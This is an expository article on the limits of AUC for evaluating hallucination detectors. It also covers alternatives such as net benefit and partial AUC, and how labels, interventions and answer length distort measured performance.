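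AUC and H can also rank models differently on real data. Hand fitted two models to a small set of bank customers to predict which would be bad risks. The model that used age, family and phone ownership had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. The model that used home value and regular payments had a higher AUC, 0.591, but a lower H, 0.035. Neither model predicted well, and the differences between them were small.

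### Flach's reply

Flach and colleagues object to the third step, where the user always finds the best threshold. Many users don't know how to find it, and the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next. They make two other assumptions:

- The threshold is the score of an output picked at random.
- The value of c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and does not depend on the threshold.

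All the costs are also doubled, so that the loss equals the ordinary error rate when the two mistakes are equally bad. Since c averages 0.5 and is independent of the threshold, the expected loss is the average error rate. We can find it by considering which class the random output belongs to.

If the output is grounded, which has probability 1 − π, on average half of the grounded outputs score above it and a share 1 − AUC of the ungrounded ones score below it. If it is ungrounded, which has probability π, a share 1 − AUC of the grounded outputs score above it and half of the ungrounded ones score below it. Weighting these mistakes by the sizes of the classes gives

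expected loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²]/2

The last term is the same for every detector, so the expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises. The assumptions about costs and thresholds are also the same for every detector, which answers Hand's charge of inconsistency.

But these assumptions describe an unusual way to use a detector. At a base rate of 2%, the expected loss is 0.488 for both A and B, 0.480 for a perfect detector and 0.500 for random scores. Even a perfect detector does badly because using a random output's score as the threshold flags half of all outputs on average, and nearly all of those are grounded.

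Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) make a similar objection in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*. They accept that AUC is consistent in *screening*, where a team can review only a certain share of outputs and takes those with the highest scores, so the threshold should depend on the detector. But they call AUC inappropriate even there, because it treats every share, from almost none to almost all, as equally likely. If the team knows the share, it should measure performance at that share. In the example, A finds more ungrounded outputs if reviewers can check fewer than about 3,000 of the 10,000, and B finds more if they can check more.

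The two sides agree on the algebra. Hand shows that AUC can't be used to measure the losses of a team that knows its costs and sets its threshold to match. Flach and colleagues show that the inconsistency comes from combining AUC with optimal thresholds, and that AUC measures expected loss consistently under other assumptions. Few teams satisfy those assumptions, so a team usually still can't work out from a rise in AUC how much it will save.

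Flach and colleagues also show that the H measure is a variation on an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which gives every cost ratio equal weight. They consider Hand's bell-shaped weights no less arbitrary than equal ones.

### Measures that depend on a decision

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to check which measures appeared in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two non-healthcare conferences, and AUC was at the healthcare one. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are.

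They recommend choosing a measure based on whether the number of flags is limited and whether the team already knows its threshold. AUC suits a team that will have a limit but doesn't yet know what it is. They recommend net benefit if the team can decide on each output separately and knows its threshold.

Work on detectors of ungrounded outputs still relies heavily on AUC. *OpenHalDet* includes a separate analysis of how long each detector takes to run, but this analysis doesn't cover the harm from a detector's mistakes.

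#### True positive rate at a fixed false positive rate

The simplest alternative is to set a maximum false alarm rate and report the share of ungrounded outputs the detector catches at that rate. With a limit of 1%, A catches 60% and B catches 2.4%. The evaluator should choose the limit before seeing the results, since a limit of 41% would favour B.

Testing a detector at a strict limit on the false positive rate also requires many grounded outputs. With 500, the five highest scores set the 1% threshold. A detector whose true false positive rate is exactly 1% will still flag either fewer than three or more than seven of the 500 in about one test out of four.

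When a language model answers only yes or no, the wording of the prompt acts as part of the threshold. Kim and colleagues tried four versions of a prompt on four models and found that a model's false positive rate could change by 10 to 37 percentage points between versions, while the order of the models hardly changed. A team can therefore use someone else's test to learn which model is likely to do better, but it has to measure the false positive rate with its own prompt.

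#### Partial AUC

If the team can name only a range of acceptable false positive rates, it can use the *partial AUC*, the area under the ROC curve within that range. Dividing this area by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate within it. For false positive rates from 0 to 5%, this average is 0.55 for A and 0.06 for B. From 30% to 60%, it is 0.78 for A and 0.95 for B.

A partial AUC covers a range of false positive rates and gives every rate within it equal weight. The evaluator has to choose both ends of the range. This avoids averaging over thresholds that nobody would use, but it doesn't account for the costs of mistakes. Hand and Anagnostopoulos note that whether a partial AUC is consistent across detectors depends on how the evaluator chooses the range and how the user sets the threshold within it.

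#### Net benefit

*Net benefit* counts the ungrounded outputs that a detector catches and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, give the formula as

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

Here N is the number of outputs and p is the probability at which the team would be equally willing to flag an output or let it pass. If catching one ungrounded output is worth 20 false alarms, p is 1/21 and each false alarm subtracts 1/20 of a catch. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many false alarms a catch is worth and know the base rate in real use.

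The next table gives the net benefit per 10,000 outputs at a base rate of 2%. A operates at a false positive rate of 1%, which gives 120 catches and 98 false alarms. B operates at 41%, which gives 200 catches and 4,018 false alarms.

| One catch is worth | A | B | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 110 | −202 | −780 |
| 20 false alarms | 115 | −1 | −290 |
| 49 false alarms | 118 | 118 | 0 |
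| 100 false alarms | 119 | 160 | 102 |

Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero, so a negative number means the team would do better without the detector. The unit is one caught ungrounded output, so in the last row, switching from A to B is worth as much as catching 41 more ungrounded outputs with no extra false alarms.

The same calculation can change the choice between the reference checkers in *HALLMARK*. Among 10,000 references of which 2% are false, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 95 and wrongly flag 490, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 183 and wrongly flag 1,578. Sonnet's precision is lower, at 10%, but it catches 88 more false references, with about 12 extra false alarms for each. Conference organisers who consider a catch worth more than 12 false alarms should prefer Sonnet, provided they have enough people to check all the flags.

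Chi and Birbil argue that neither AUC nor calibration shows whether using a model is better than treating everyone or no one at a given threshold. They train a simple points-based model to maximise net benefit across several thresholds, rather than only using net benefit to compare finished models. In their tests on eight public datasets and a large set of credit records, the model was competitive with standard methods.

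#### When costs or base rates are uncertain

A team that can't settle on one exchange rate between false positives and false negatives may still be able to rule out most rates. Flores and colleagues average the loss over a limited range of costs. Their method moves any predicted probability outside the corresponding range to the nearer end, then computes an ordinary measure of prediction error with an adjustment for the labels.

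They applied it to preventing breast cancer with the drug tamoxifen. Different authorities recommend treatment when a woman's risk exceeds 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Of the four models they compared, a logistic regression that included breast density had the highest AUC, at 0.606. A model tuned to the 2% threshold had an AUC of 0.591 and the worst prediction error across all possible thresholds. Yet between 1.66% and 3%, its average loss was 0.0123, against 0.0153 for each of the others. A clinic that chose by AUC would therefore have rejected the model that did best within the range of recommended thresholds.

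The base rate can be uncertain too, for example when several products will use the same detector. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) fix the relative cost of the two mistakes and average net benefit over a range of base rates. They space the rates evenly in log-odds, so about half the weight in a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 falls below 1 in 1,000.

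One example of the approach, with equal costs, uses predictions of which hospital patients would die. AUC was higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but accuracy was lower for African American patients across the range of death rates. The model ranked African American patients' risks well, but its predicted probabilities for them were badly miscalibrated. The public dataset was too small to establish that the same gap exists among patients in general.

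## Using AUC to compare interventions on a model or on a detector

When a team reports AUC before and after an intervention, the numbers may come from any of three kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | What changes | The two classes in each pair | What a higher AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector comparison | The detector, on the same outputs | Ungrounded and grounded outputs | The new detector ranks these outputs better |
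| Model comparison | The model, with the same detector | Ungrounded and grounded outputs, newly generated | The new model's ungrounded outputs are easier to tell from its grounded ones |
| Effect size | The model, prompt or retriever | Outputs with and without the intervention | Outputs with the intervention tend to score higher |

### A new detector on the same outputs

In a detector comparison, both detectors rank the same pairs, so the difference in AUC is the share of pairs the new detector corrects minus the share it newly gets wrong. In the earlier example with nine answers, a new detector that raised AUC from 0.80 to 0.90 may have corrected two of the four wrong pairs, or corrected all four and misordered two others.

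Belenky and colleagues compared their classifier and their judge in this way, on the same 442 records, so neither had an easier test than the other. This matters because AUC depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the detector. A post on the data-science blog EFAVDB demonstrates this with a classifier that never changes. Its task is to decide whether a hidden number is positive from one noisy reading, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The post draws the hidden numbers from bell curves of three widths, all centred on zero, and plots an ROC curve for each. The expected AUCs for these settings are:

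| Standard deviation of the hidden numbers | Expected AUC |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 |

With the widest curve, most hidden numbers are far enough from zero that one reading of each is enough to tell its sign, but with the narrowest, all of them are so close to zero that the reading is almost pure noise.

EFAVDB recommends reporting a fixed baseline model's AUC alongside the new model's. Subtracting the baseline's AUC corrects only roughly for the test's difficulty, because equal gains in AUC do not correspond to equal gains in separation. A single AUC is most informative when the test cases resemble those in real use. Even then, a test full of easy cases can push every detector's AUC close to 1 and hide improvements on the hard ones.

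### The same detector on a changed model's outputs

When comparing models, the intervention changes how hard the detector's task is. Suppose a model's ungrounded outputs are either blatant, such as an invented quotation, or subtle, such as a slightly overstated finding. The detector scores a blatant output higher than a random grounded one 98% of the time, and a subtle output higher 70% of the time. Training the model then removes most of the blatant errors and none of the subtle ones.

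| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant ungrounded outputs | 80 | 10 |
| Subtle ungrounded outputs | 20 | 20 |
| All ungrounded outputs | 100 | 30 |
| AUC | 0.924 | 0.793 |

The AUC for a mixture is the average of the AUCs for each type, weighted by how many ungrounded outputs are of that type:

- Before: (80 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.70)/100 = 0.924
- After: (10 × 0.98 + 20 × 0.70)/30 = 0.793

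The model produces 70% fewer ungrounded outputs, but the detector's AUC falls by 0.13 because most of the remaining errors are hard to detect. The detector is no worse than before at recognising either the easy errors or the hard ones.

This calculation assumes that the scores of grounded outputs are distributed as before, which may not hold because the repaired outputs are now grounded too. Suppose the model writes 1,000 outputs, and repairing 70 of them raises the number of grounded outputs from 900 to 970. If the original 900 keep their scores, the AUC falls to between 0.736 and 0.808, whatever scores the 70 repaired outputs have.

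AUC can also rise when a model gets worse. If a faulty update added 200 blatant errors to the original 100 ungrounded outputs and the grounded scores stayed the same, AUC would rise from 0.924 to 0.961. Easy grounded outputs can also raise AUC. If the trained model replaced a random half of its grounded answers with "the documents do not say", and the detector scored all of these below every ungrounded output, AUC would rise from 0.793 to 0.897. The model would be less helpful and would make no fewer errors.

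A team has to label the outputs before it can calculate AUC, and those labels already show that ungrounded outputs fell from 100 to 30. That count is the better measure of what the training did to the model. The AUC is still useful for deciding whether to keep the detector. Suppose the team uses a threshold that flags 10% of grounded outputs, 95% of blatant errors and 30% of subtle ones. The detector misses 18 of the 100 ungrounded outputs before training and 14 or 15 of the 30 afterwards. Slightly fewer errors get through, but precision drops from 48% to about 14%, so reviewers spend a much larger share of their time on false alarms.

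If the team changes the model and the detector together, a single before-and-after comparison can hide both improvements. Suppose a new detector is as good as the old one on blatant errors but ranks subtle ones correctly 85% of the time.

| | Old model's outputs | New model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 0.924 | 0.793 |
| New detector | 0.954 | 0.893 |

Scoring both sets of outputs with both detectors shows that the new detector is better on each set. A reader who saw only the old system's AUC of 0.924 and the new system's 0.893 would think something had got worse.

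### When an intervention changes some of the outcomes

An intervention can also distort AUC if it changes some outputs after the detector has scored them. For example, a detector might score a model's drafts before an automatic repair step rewrites some of them, while people label only the final answers. If the detector correctly flags a draft and the repair succeeds, the flag counts as a false alarm.

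Suppose a detector grades 100 drafts high and 100 low, and 50 of the 200 are ungrounded. The next table compares two repair steps.

| | Ungrounded answers graded high | Ungrounded answers graded low | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Repair fixes 20 drafts graded high | 20 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Repair fixes 10 drafts of each grade | 30 | 0 | 0.79 |

Each repair step prevents 20 ungrounded answers, but one lowers the AUC and the other raises it, even though the detector's grade for each draft stays the same.

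*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) studies this problem in hospitals. A hospital may use a model to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, while its staff phone discharged patients to prevent readmissions. The hospital wants to know how well the model predicts what would happen without the calls. If it assigns the calls at random, an AUC computed only on the patients who were not called is unbiased, but this wastes the data from the patients who were called.

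A tempting shortcut is to calculate AUC separately for the two groups and average the results according to the share of patients in each. Chen and colleagues show that the error is

true AUC − averaged AUC = α × (true AUC − 0.5) − β × σ

Here σ is the covariance between a case's rank under the model and the change the intervention makes to that case's probability of the outcome. The numbers α and β depend on the share of cases treated and how common the outcome is with and without treatment. If the repair step that fixes only high-graded drafts runs on a random half of all drafts, α is −0.24, β is 3.92 and σ is −0.025. The averaged AUC is then 0.65, which is 0.05 too low.

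Averaging the AUC can also select the wrong model. If the intervention prevents bad outcomes, a model's averaged AUC falls when it gives high scores to the cases that the intervention helps most. A worse model, whose high scores go to cases that benefit less, can then have the higher averaged AUC. In a simulated trial based on real records of antibiotic resistance, this happened often enough that averaging ranked the models less accurately than using the control group alone.

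Chen and colleagues propose reweighting treated cases to resemble cases that would or would not have had the outcome without treatment. They do this once using each case's estimated risk without treatment and once using the estimated effect of treatment, then average the results. Using data from a trial of 1,518 patients, they tested whether a newer readmission model was better than the hospital's existing index. The standard method needed over 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the reweighted method needed 200. This reduction in sample size depends on random assignment and on good estimates of risk and treatment effect.

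### AUC as the size of an effect

AUC can also compare outputs directly, without dividing them into grounded and ungrounded. The two classes are the outputs with the intervention and the outputs without it. If reviewers grade every output and higher grades are better, AUC is the chance that a random output with the intervention has a higher grade than a random one without it. Statisticians call this the *probability of superiority*.

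AUC can also be read as a percentile. *Who's Winning?* (2026) explains that the probability of superiority is one half plus the expected difference in quantile between the groups. An AUC of 0.62 therefore means that outputs with the intervention rank, on average, at the 62nd percentile of outputs without it.

Because AUC uses only order, this effect size suits ordinal grades but does not measure how much the outputs improved. Suppose one intervention raises three grades from 70.0, 70.1 and 70.2 to 70.3, 70.4 and 70.5. Every new grade is above every old one, so the AUC is 1. Another intervention raises grades of 20, 50 and 80 to 40, 70 and 100. The new grade is higher in only six of the nine pairs of old and new grades, so the AUC is 0.67. The first intervention has the higher AUC despite its smaller gain because that gain is larger relative to the spread of the grades.

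#### Comparing the same prompt

The probability of superiority also pairs outputs from different prompts, so it can disagree with what happens on most individual prompts. For example, suppose a change to the system has these effects:

| Prompt | Grade without the change | Grade with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |

Grades improve on two of the three prompts. But when we compare every new grade with every old one, the new grade is higher in only three of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.33. Statisticians call this kind of disagreement Hand's paradox. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) notes that guaranteeing that the two comparisons agree requires strong assumptions, such as that the intervention adds the same amount to every outcome.

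Researchers who study language models can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, so they can report the share of prompts on which the output improves as well as the AUC. If outputs vary from run to run, they can repeat each prompt. Medical researchers generally cannot calculate the share of patients who benefit from a treatment, because they usually observe each patient either with it or without it.

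#### What the whole curve adds

In a randomised experiment, the AUC between the two groups estimates a causal effect. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (Li and Yu, 2026) defines the ROC curve and the AUC over the outcomes that every unit would have with and without treatment. The experiment reveals only one of these outcomes per unit, but random assignment allows both the curve and the AUC to be estimated from the observed ranks.

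Each point on this curve gives the share of treated outcomes that would be good enough for a given top fraction of the control group, such as the top 10%. Li and Yu show why a team might want the whole curve with an example in which both groups' outcomes are normally distributed. The control outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the treated outcomes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3.

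| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.624 |
| Treated outcomes above the control group's top-10% mark | 46.3% |
| Treated outcomes below the control group's bottom-10% mark | 22.3% |

The mean and the AUC both suggest an improvement, but the treatment more than doubles the share of very bad outcomes. A uniform upward shift with the same AUC would have reduced that share from 10% to about 4%. A team deploying a model whose bad answers are dangerous would need to know whether that share had risen or fallen.

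Li and Yu apply the method to an experiment on online learning in Ecuadorian high schools. They compare students who received lottery tickets for completing lessons with a placebo group. The study-time index combines minutes online, active days and completed lessons, so its scale has no direct meaning, and they use only the students' ranks. About 12.8% of the lottery group scored above the cutoff for the top 10% of the placebo group, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.2% to 14.3%. At the median, the confidence interval was consistent with no effect, and an index of test scores showed no clear effect anywhere in the distribution.

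The curve shows that more students reached high study times. It does not show who those students were or how much they would have studied without the lottery, so it does not establish the suggestion that the lottery benefits students with high study times.

The assignment method also affects the significance test. Experimenters sometimes balance the groups on known traits when assigning people, and a team might similarly balance its questions by topic. *Covariate Adjustment for Wilcoxon Two Sample Statistic and Test* (2026) shows that the false-alarm rate of the usual Mann–Whitney test then depends on the balancing scheme, and offers an adjusted test that avoids this dependence.

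### Searching for side effects

An intervention on a language model often changes behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a five-step method that uses AUC to check descriptions of such changes.

1. Sort prompts into groups on similar subjects, and collect answers from the original and the modified model.
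2. For each group, show a language model about 20 answers from each version and ask it to describe how they differ. This description is the hypothesis.
3. Show a second language model the hypothesis and one answer to a new prompt, without revealing which version wrote it. Ask for a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer matches the original model.
4. Calculate the AUC of these scores, treating the original model's answers as the class that should score higher.
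5. Apply a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to each hypothesis, with a correction that aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of those accepted.

They first tested the method on differences they had created by instructing one copy of a model to adopt a persona, such as a supporter of gun rights. They ran it four times for each of 36 personas, and at least one accepted hypothesis identified the persona every time, even though the prompts were about other subjects. The average AUC was 0.94 on new prompts from the same group and 0.88 on prompts from other groups.

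They then studied three real interventions. *Distillation* trained a model on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. *Knowledge editing* changed ten facts by altering a model's weights directly. *Unlearning* trained a model to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from three public collections: Persona (opinions and traits), BOLD (unfinished sentences from Wikipedia) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs, with their mean AUC in parentheses.

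| Intervention | Scored answers per hypothesis | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 120 | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

Some of the accepted hypotheses describe changes that a standard test did not detect. After the ten edits, a yes/no test of the model's traits showed almost no change, but the model often drifted into politics involving Albania, Belarus or the USSR, perhaps because one of the edits had "Tirana" as its new answer. The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected, but it also rejected harmful statements more consistently. The unlearned model gave vaguer and less accurate completions on BOLD, although no hypothesis about it had an AUC above 0.644.

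The counts in the table are not directly comparable because the tests differed in sensitivity. If a hypothesis has no predictive value, the standard error of its AUC is about 1/√(3N), where N is the number of scored answers. By a strict planning estimate, an AUC has to reach about 0.68 to be significant with 120 answers, 0.64 with 200 and 0.60 with 400. The correction for multiple tests becomes more lenient as more hypotheses pass, so some AUCs below these values were also significant. Knowledge editing may therefore have more accepted hypotheses than distillation on BOLD partly because its test was more sensitive. Unlearning had the most sensitive test and still produced the fewest accepted hypotheses, which strengthens the evidence that its side effects on these prompts were small.

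The mean AUCs in the table also leave out every hypothesis that failed. Across all hypotheses, the averages were 0.675 for distillation, 0.627 for knowledge editing and 0.502 for unlearning. Replacing the model that scores the answers with one of Google's Gemini models lowered the figure for knowledge editing to 0.567, but the order of the three interventions stayed the same. The AUC therefore depends partly on how well the scoring model can apply the hypothesis.

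In this study, AUC measures how easily the scoring model can recognise a change, not how much the change matters. A small difference in tone can produce an AUC close to 1 if it appears in every answer. But if an intervention makes 5% of answers dangerous and leaves the rest unchanged, the AUC is only 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, even when the scoring model identifies every dangerous answer. By Pope and colleagues' planning formula, a team would need about 3,300 scored answers for an 80% chance of detecting this effect, even if it tested only one hypothesis. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare failures.

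### Comparisons that go round in a circle

A team with several interventions may want to rank them by comparing each pair. This can fail even when every comparison is correct. Suppose three interventions produce outputs with these grades:

- A: 2, 4, 9
- B: 1, 6, 8
- C: 3, 5, 7

| Comparison | Pairs won | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 beats 1; 4 beats 1; 9 beats 1, 6 and 8 | 5/9 |
| B against C | 6 beats 3 and 5; 8 beats 3, 5 and 7 | 5/9 |
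| C against A | 3 beats 2; 5 beats 2 and 4; 7 beats 2 and 4 | 5/9 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ranking agrees with all three results. More data from the same distributions would not help, because the cycle is a property of the distributions. It can arise because each effect-size AUC compares a pair of interventions. Detector comparisons avoid the problem because each detector has a single AUC on a given set of outputs, so detectors can always be put in order by AUC.

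Circles can appear in real data. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio and the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristics Curve* (Demler and Demler, 2023) compared survival times in four arms of a large medical trial. Patients in arm A tended to outlive those in B, those in B to outlive those in C, those in C to outlive those in D, and those in D to outlive those in A. The differences were very weak, so chance may have produced this circle.

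In any circle of three, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at least one AUC must be 0.618 or lower. No circle of any length can have all its AUCs above 0.75. If A beats B and B beats C, each with an AUC of at least 0.71, C cannot beat A. Demler and Demler also show that circles cannot occur among normal distributions, or among distributions that differ only by a shift.

Comparing every intervention with the same baseline always gives a ranking, but the ranking can depend on the baseline. In the example, the order is C, A, B with A as the baseline. With B it is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A. Ranking by the mean also avoids circles, but it requires more than ordinal grades. In the example it gives a tie, because all three means are 5. If the only possible grades are "grounded" and "ungrounded", circles cannot occur, because the intervention with the larger share of grounded outputs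 wins every comparison.

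## How labels, answer length and pooled data affect AUC

AUC compares ungrounded outputs with grounded ones, so someone must first label each output as one or the other. The labeling rule can change the AUC even when the detector and the outputs stay the same.

### Where to cut a graded judgement

Suppose reviewers grade eight answers from 1 (invented) to 5 (fully supported), and two detectors score the same answers:

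| Reviewers' grade | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

AUC needs two classes, so the team has to decide which grades count as ungrounded.

| Grades counted as ungrounded | AUC of A | AUC of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
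| 1 to 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Detector A finds the serious errors but gives low scores to the two answers with small ones. Detector B responds to any fault, but it gives its highest score to an answer with a small one. A therefore has the higher AUC at the first two cuts, and B has the higher AUC at the last. The grades are ordinal, so the numbers don't show where the cut belongs. A team should use one of the first two rows if it would publish an answer with a slight overstatement, and the last row otherwise.

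In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) made an early case for using AUC to evaluate scores that check text against a source. Most earlier work had measured whether an automatic score ranked whole systems in a similar order to human judges, which doesn't show whether the score can catch a particular bad output. Honovich and colleagues collected 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking claims and paraphrases, and converted their labels to yes or no. In SummEval, a set of summaries, three experts had rated each summary from 1 to 5. The paper counted a summary as grounded only if all three gave it a 5, and 81.6% passed.

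The best of the 12 measures, which used a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, had an average AUC of 0.815. Averaging the scores of the three best measures raised this to 0.860. The team then inspected 80 outputs that all three had misclassified and found that the human label was wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 outputs, only 10 labels were wrong. Label errors are therefore more common among the hard cases, which distinguish one good detector from another.

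### Word overlap as a label

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers generate labels automatically. The next two studies are about whether answers are correct, not whether documents support them. AUC works the same way, with "incorrect" in place of "ungrounded".

A common way to label an answer as correct or incorrect is to compare it with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a score between 0 and 1 based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The shared word makes up all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer. ROUGE-L combines the two shares as 2 × (1 × 1/6)/(1 + 1/6) = 0.29. With the common cut-off of 0.3, the answer counts as incorrect.

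Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested how much such labels affect published results. They used about 11,600 questions from three public datasets (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD), answers from two small open models (Llama and Mistral), and six detectors. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The judge counted refusals as incorrect.

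To find out which labels were better, three people checked each of 200 Mistral answers. They agreed with about 40% of ROUGE-L's "incorrect" labels and 74% of the judge's. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered incorrect. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so it overstates how often the methods are wrong on ordinary answers.

The largest changes in AUC came from Mistral's answers to NQ-Open:

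| Detector | AUC with ROUGE-L labels | AUC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

*Perplexity* measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and *semantic entropy* measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. The labels also affect the order of the detectors, with semantic entropy moving from fourth place to first. Across both models and all three datasets, 28 of the 36 AUCs fell with the judge's labels and eight rose.

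#### What "45.9%" refers to

Janiak and colleagues summarise these results as performance drops of "up to 45.9%". That figure belongs to perplexity, whose AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The same fall gives several percentages:

| Reading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in points | 0.852 − 0.584 | 26.8 points |
| Share of the old score | 0.268 / 0.852 | 31.5% |
| Share of the new score | 0.268 / 0.584 | 45.9% |
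| Share of the old margin above chance | 0.268 / 0.352 | 76% |

The published figure is therefore the drop divided by the new, lower score. Most readers would take a percentage drop as a share of the starting value. If they took 45.9% off 0.852, they would get 0.461 and conclude that perplexity ranks answers worse than random scores do. If they read the figure as 45.9 percentage points, they would get 0.393.

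Another table in the same work divides by the old score instead. As a result, the same fall in eRank's average AUC on Llama's answers, from 0.765 to 0.638, appears as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in the other. Reporting both the old and new AUCs keeps readers from mistaking these for two different results.

Only the labels changed in this comparison. If the judge's labels are closer to the truth, the fall in AUC shows how much the ROUGE-L labels overstated perplexity's ability to detect incorrect answers.

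### Random label errors and shared ones

Some label errors do less harm than others. Suppose a share a of the outputs labelled ungrounded are really grounded, a share b of those labelled grounded are really ungrounded, and the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores. A pair with two correct labels is in the right order with a probability equal to the true AUC. If one label is wrong, both outputs belong to the same class, so the probability is 0.5. If both are wrong, it is 1 − AUC. Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives

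measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If both shares are 10%, a true AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and a true AUC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. The better detector still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so random errors make the difference between two detectors look smaller than it is.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish random label errors from those related to the detector's scores. They call AUC "noisy but unbiased" when the errors are random, which is true of the order of the detectors but not of their AUC values. When the errors are related to the scores, AUC can be biased towards one detector, and collecting more outputs won't correct the bias.

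They compared seven ways of labelling answers across four datasets, four models and eight detection methods, and had four people check 450 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. These are the results against one of the four people:

| Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut at 0.1 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-L, cut at 0.3 | 0.21 |
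| ROUGE-L, cut at 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Language model as judge | 0.85 |
| Another person | 0.83 to 0.85 |

The judge agreed with this person about as well as other people did. ROUGE-L depended heavily on the cut-off, and a poor cut-off can give nearly every answer the same label. AUC can't be calculated if every label is the same.

This can happen with more advanced measures too. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found that two automatic measures labelled every response in two dialogue datasets as a hallucination. Most of the responses were hallucinations, so both measures appeared to agree with human labels. GPT-4 agreed best with human labels on average across the paper's datasets.

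### When length drives both the label and the score

Answer length is the best-documented cause of related errors. As the Paris example shows, ROUGE-L gives a correct answer a lower score when it is longer than its reference. Janiak and colleagues found that Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct.

Some detectors also respond to length. One common score is based on the probability the model gave its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12. The longer answer looks riskier even though the model was equally confident in every token.

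Suppose a model writes 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are correct. A detector that measures only length has a true AUC of 0.50. Now suppose the labelling method labels the short answers accurately but marks every long answer incorrect. The incorrect class then contains 100 long answers and 50 short ones, and the correct class contains 50 short ones. Every long answer outscores every answer in the correct class, and the short ones tie, which counts as half. The measured AUC is therefore (100 + 25)/150 = 0.83, although length doesn't predict whether an answer is correct.

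Janiak and colleagues produced a similar effect by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers without adding facts. With ROUGE-L labels, the AUC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

#### Detectors that measure only length

A length-only detector is a useful baseline, but the two studies disagree about how well it does. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, length competed with established methods when the labels came from word overlap or a similar comparison, and ranked last when the labels came from language-model judges. Janiak and colleagues used judge labels and still found length competitive when they gave the models a few example answers:

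| Detector | Average AUC, Llama | Average AUC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

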